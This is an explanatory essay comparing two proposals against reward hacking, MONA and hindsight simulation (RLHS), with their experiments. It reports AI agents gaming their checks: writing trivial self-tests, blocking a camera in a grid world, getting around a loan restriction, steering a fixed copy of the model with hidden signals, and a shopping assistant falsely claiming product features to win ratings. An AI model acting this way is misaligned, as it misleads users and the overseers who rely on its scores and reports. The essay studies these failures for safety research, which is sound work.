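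Suppose an overseer approves half of an agent's ordinary plans but every plan with a detailed table of risks, even when the agent has made up the risks. At first, 1% of the plans contain a made-up table. The developer repeatedly trains the agent to write more plans like the approved ones. Each round doubles the odds of a made-up table, so 56% of plans contain one after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Picking the best-looking plan already favours overrated plans, an effect called the optimizer's curse, but training also makes the agent produce more of them.

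Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured an effect of this kind in a shopping assistant built on a small language model. Training rewarded the assistant for how satisfied customers were before they found out what they had bought. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had changed its claims much more than its estimates of what was true.

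Another language model played the customers in training, so the experiment shows what happens when a judge is easy to please but doesn't measure how often people are. In 2025, two research groups proposed remedies for flawed approval that differ on when the overseer should judge. One wants the overseer to judge each step by foresight, without seeing what it led to. The other wants evaluators to see a simulated outcome before they judge.

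### Tricks that take more than one step

Developers often reward an agent for results that arrive long after the decisions behind them. When the agent takes step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)

where r(i) is the reward for that step, T is the last step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The agent therefore learns to take a step that earns nothing now if it leads to a large reward later.

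Ordinary training passes a later reward back to earlier decisions, which is useful when the reward measures what the company wants. But suppose the billing agent writes a program in week seven to compare invoices, and in week nine the company rewards the agent for the share of invoices that match. A program that ignores small differences will report more matches, so the agent learns from the week-nine reward to write lenient comparison programs.

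*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step if the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high reward but are not enough individually. In this example, the lenient program earns nothing until the agent runs it, and running an honest program would not produce the inflated score.

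### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose training the agent to maximise only

r(i) + A(i)

where r(i) is the immediate reward and A(i) is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the training looks one step ahead while the overseer looks as far ahead as they can. The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the step.

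A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns to do so by taking steps that the overseer expects to lead to good results. In the billing example, the reward for the lenient program would depend only on the overseer's judgment of it in week seven. If the overseer didn't notice that it was lenient, the reward would be no higher than for an honest program, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the lenient one.

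Farquhar and colleagues first tested this on programming problems. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a problem and then a program that passed them. Another language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

Both training methods used the same scores, and the test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose the agent can write either thorough tests or trivial ones, and both kinds are correct and earn 0.1. Its program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training (with γ = 1) credits the decision to write thorough tests with 0.7 (0.1 + 0.6) and the decision to write trivial ones with 1.1 (0.1 + 1). MONA credits either decision with 0.1.

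After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned higher scores in training but did worse on good tests the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried tricks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

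This result is clear, but the task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to get around a restriction on what information it could use, but MONA did not.

### A camera and an overseer who makes mistakes

To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost a hundredth of a point per move. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, when the camera would detect the box and end the game. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole for two points.

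They calculated the approval from how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, and varied how many steps ahead they trained agents to look. With perfect approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents trained to look much further ahead learned to block the camera.

Next they added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. As the errors grew, the agent had to be trained over a longer time horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a setting at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. Removing the approval led to less cheating than very error-prone approval did, but the agent then needed training over a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

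This is somewhat encouraging for inexperienced overseers, who don't need perfect foresight to train a useful agent. But the errors in the experiment were random, while people's errors are often systematic. Most players in Sterman's investment game overlooked pending deliveries. If those players approved an agent's steps, they would consistently reward it for ordering too much, and it would learn to do so.

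The researchers could also see which agents were cheating, so they knew which settings were safe. When blocking the camera required more boxes, they could safely train agents to look further ahead. The developer of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent is unlikely to learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo could learn such moves because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won.

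The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately predicts how well the overseer would finish the task from each step onward, a perfectly trained agent will do at least as well on average as the overseer would. That accuracy is a demanding assumption, because a manager whose longest project took three weeks may not know how well they would finish a twelve-week one.

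MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. It removes the reward for setting up later tricks, but the agent still gains by making the current step look better than it is. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. A chatbot could flatter the user in a single reply. The billing agent could describe a poor comparison program so persuasively that the overseer approves it.

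MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't use a multi-step trick. The agent may have learned bad behavior in earlier training, or a step that the overseer likes may happen to set up a trick. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. The best models can now complete far longer tasks than they could then.

The size of a step matters because the agent can still carry out a trick within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A larger step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to hide a trick. A step should also be well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For the billing agent, that might mean scoring the transfer of one batch of customers at a time and always scoring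 the deletion of the old records separately.

As when a plan is split for human review, a smaller step gives the overseer less to judge at once, but they must still look just as far ahead.

### Showing the evaluator what happened

In the second proposal, *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what happens after an interaction with an AI and show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict it.

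They distinguish two values that a rating could reflect, both of which are averages of how well things might turn out for the person. Leaving out some of their notation, the two are

foresight value = Σ b(s)·U(s)
hindsight value = Σ w(s)·U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how well things are expected to go for the person in that state. The probabilities b(s) are what the person believes after talking to the AI, while w(s) come from a separate model of the world. The AI's own words can change b(s), but they don't change w(s) if the world model never sees the conversation.

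Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and is considering one whose resolution isn't listed. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The world model assigns a 20% chance that it has 8K, so the hindsight value of buying it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training the assistant on the customer's immediate rating therefore rewards it for the persuasion.

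Something very similar happened in one of the group's simulated conversations. Two of the three televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while the third cost $1,010 and had no listed resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

### The shopping experiments

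Liang and colleagues trained AI assistants on 10,000 comparisons between simulated shopping conversations. A larger language model played the customers, chose what to buy and rated the service. The researchers scored each customer's outcome separately from the rating. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

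Liang and colleagues trained two models. For the smaller one, immediate ratings rose almost to the maximum while the average purchase score fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. When the simulated customers learned whether their purchase had the required feature before rating the service, the trained assistant's average purchase score was 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much smaller model did the simulating, so the method didn't depend on an especially good simulator. They found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice about courses.

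Two hundred people then tested two trained assistants, with half using each one. Each person asked about a product, decided whether to buy it and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
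| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so nobody could tell from them which assistant gave better advice. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be due to chance. However, people could choose only from prepared questions and answers, and they weren't spending their own money.

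The simulations also covered only a short period, in which a customer bought one product and found out whether it had one feature. They did not include products that broke down after six months or customers who found a year later that they needed something else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

Hindsight also failed to expose some bad advice. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer would have been satisfied with its adjustable racks and would never have learned about the cheaper model. Similarly, an overseer who sees a simulation of only the approved billing plan can't tell from it whether a rejected plan would have been better.

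Liang and colleagues also work out how much a short simulation can miss. If the results in each period lie within a fixed range, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, a simulation of n periods misses at most γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two choices. With γ = 0.9 a week, a three-week simulation could miss up to 73% of that difference and a twelve-week one up to 28%. A short simulation is especially poorly suited to the billing plan, because the company judges the plan by the invoices at the end of week twelve.

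### Why the two groups disagree

Liang and colleagues argue that an AI can use its output to manipulate any prediction made after reading it, so training on predictions rewards manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues reply that training on outcomes, even simulated ones, rewards strategies that nobody understood. They describe several ways to produce the approval, listed here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

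| How the overseer scores a step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | Good steps that the overseer couldn't build on earn nothing |
| Predicts how much it will help if the agent finishes the task | Steps can still look better than they are |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a trick will score well and not mention that it is a trick |
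| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The overseer may complete a trick without realising it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Tricks that work in the simulator earn rewards |
| Waits for the real result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because judging a step is easier than planning the whole task. RLHS is closest to the fourth method, with the simulated customer in the overseer's place. The assistant gives advice, the customer acts on it, and the result affects the rating.

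They tested a version of this themselves. After the agent's first step, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score for the result became the approval for that step. The agent learned to leave signals that steered the fixed copy towards a higher score, and reward hacking returned even though the training optimized only one step at a time.

That result shows that simulated outcomes can bring back the problem MONA was meant to solve, but not that they always will. The score in that experiment rewarded something the designers didn't want, and the programming agent could cheat because it had written the tests that produced its score. In the shopping experiments, by contrast, customers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, which is hard to fake.

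MONA relies on the overseer to predict which steps will help and not to be fooled by how a step is presented, whereas RLHS relies on the evaluator to recognise a good outcome and on the simulator to show everything that matters about it. A manager with three weeks' planning experience might well be better at judging outcomes than at predicting them, since anyone can see that a customer has received a wrong invoice. But if the simulated outcome is a report from the agent's own comparison program, that report may fool the manager too.

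Farquhar and colleagues would keep training on judgments made before the outcome and deal with persuasive single steps in other ways, such as giving the overseer AI assistance. That assistance would help only if it works on long plans, and there is little evidence that it does. Their argument is strongest where a bad outcome can look good, and Liang and colleagues' where the outcome is easy to see but hard to predict.

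### What it would take to simulate twelve weeks

To give the manager useful hindsight about the billing plan, a simulator would have to include facts that aren't in the plan. If the old system's documentation is wrong, a simulator that relies on it will wrongly show the plan succeeding. The simulator would also have to include staff leaving, customers complaining, and some of the rare failures that make computer projects so expensive. It would have to run past week twelve to catch errors affecting people who pay once a year.

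The simulator's errors would also compound, as flaws in a plan's steps do. If it had a 95% chance of getting each week right, it would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. Running it many times would average out random errors, but not errors caused by a fact missing from every run.

Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since the simulator needn't see the conversation. This is easy to arrange when the simulator needs only a record of which television a customer bought, but much harder with a plan, because the agent wrote the plan and the simulator has to read it. The simulator would have to carry out the agent's steps without assuming that the agent's claims are true, for example that the list of pricing rules is complete.

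An agent can also benefit from errors in a simulator without causing them. If the simulator leaves out customers who pay once a year, a plan that mishandles them will score as well as one that doesn't. With enough training, the agent may learn to neglect whatever the simulator omits.

Finding such gaps requires comparing the simulator with reality. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to do this for simulated users of a chatbot. Language models play a user from a written description, a judge compares their behaviour with the real user's, and another model rewrites the description. A description can look reasonable until the comparison shows what is missing. Real conversations are short and plentiful, but a company has very few finished twelve-week projects to check its simulator against.

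### Later experiments

In the camera experiment, MONA's overseer was a formula that contained the right answer plus some noise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the formula with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely each step was to belong to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the estimates.

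In the original published results, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Learning to recognise cheating also requires somebody to identify examples of it, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can.

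*HINT-SD* (2026) applies hindsight to longer tasks, using a method that reviews an agent's run and gives feedback on selected steps. In one example, it identified a missing access token for a music service at turn 14 and a related coding error at turn 15. An agent can learn more from this feedback than from a general comment that the task failed. The method scored well above the strongest alternatives on two benchmarks.

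*RELACE* (2026) assigns credit to every step of a finished run. The researchers show a fixed copy of the model the final outcome and measure how much this changes the probability the copy gives to each action the agent took. Both methods let later events influence the training of earlier steps, which MONA forbids.

Higher benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement, because reward hacking also produces high scores. A fair test would train one copy of an agent on judgments made before the outcome and another on judgments made after it, using a task that takes many weeks. It would measure success in a way that neither the agent nor the overseer could influence, and it would include overseers who had completed plans of different lengths. The MONA and RLHS experiments had neither tasks that long nor overseers chosen this way. Their tasks ended after a few steps or a single purchase, and approval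 came mostly from formulas and language models.
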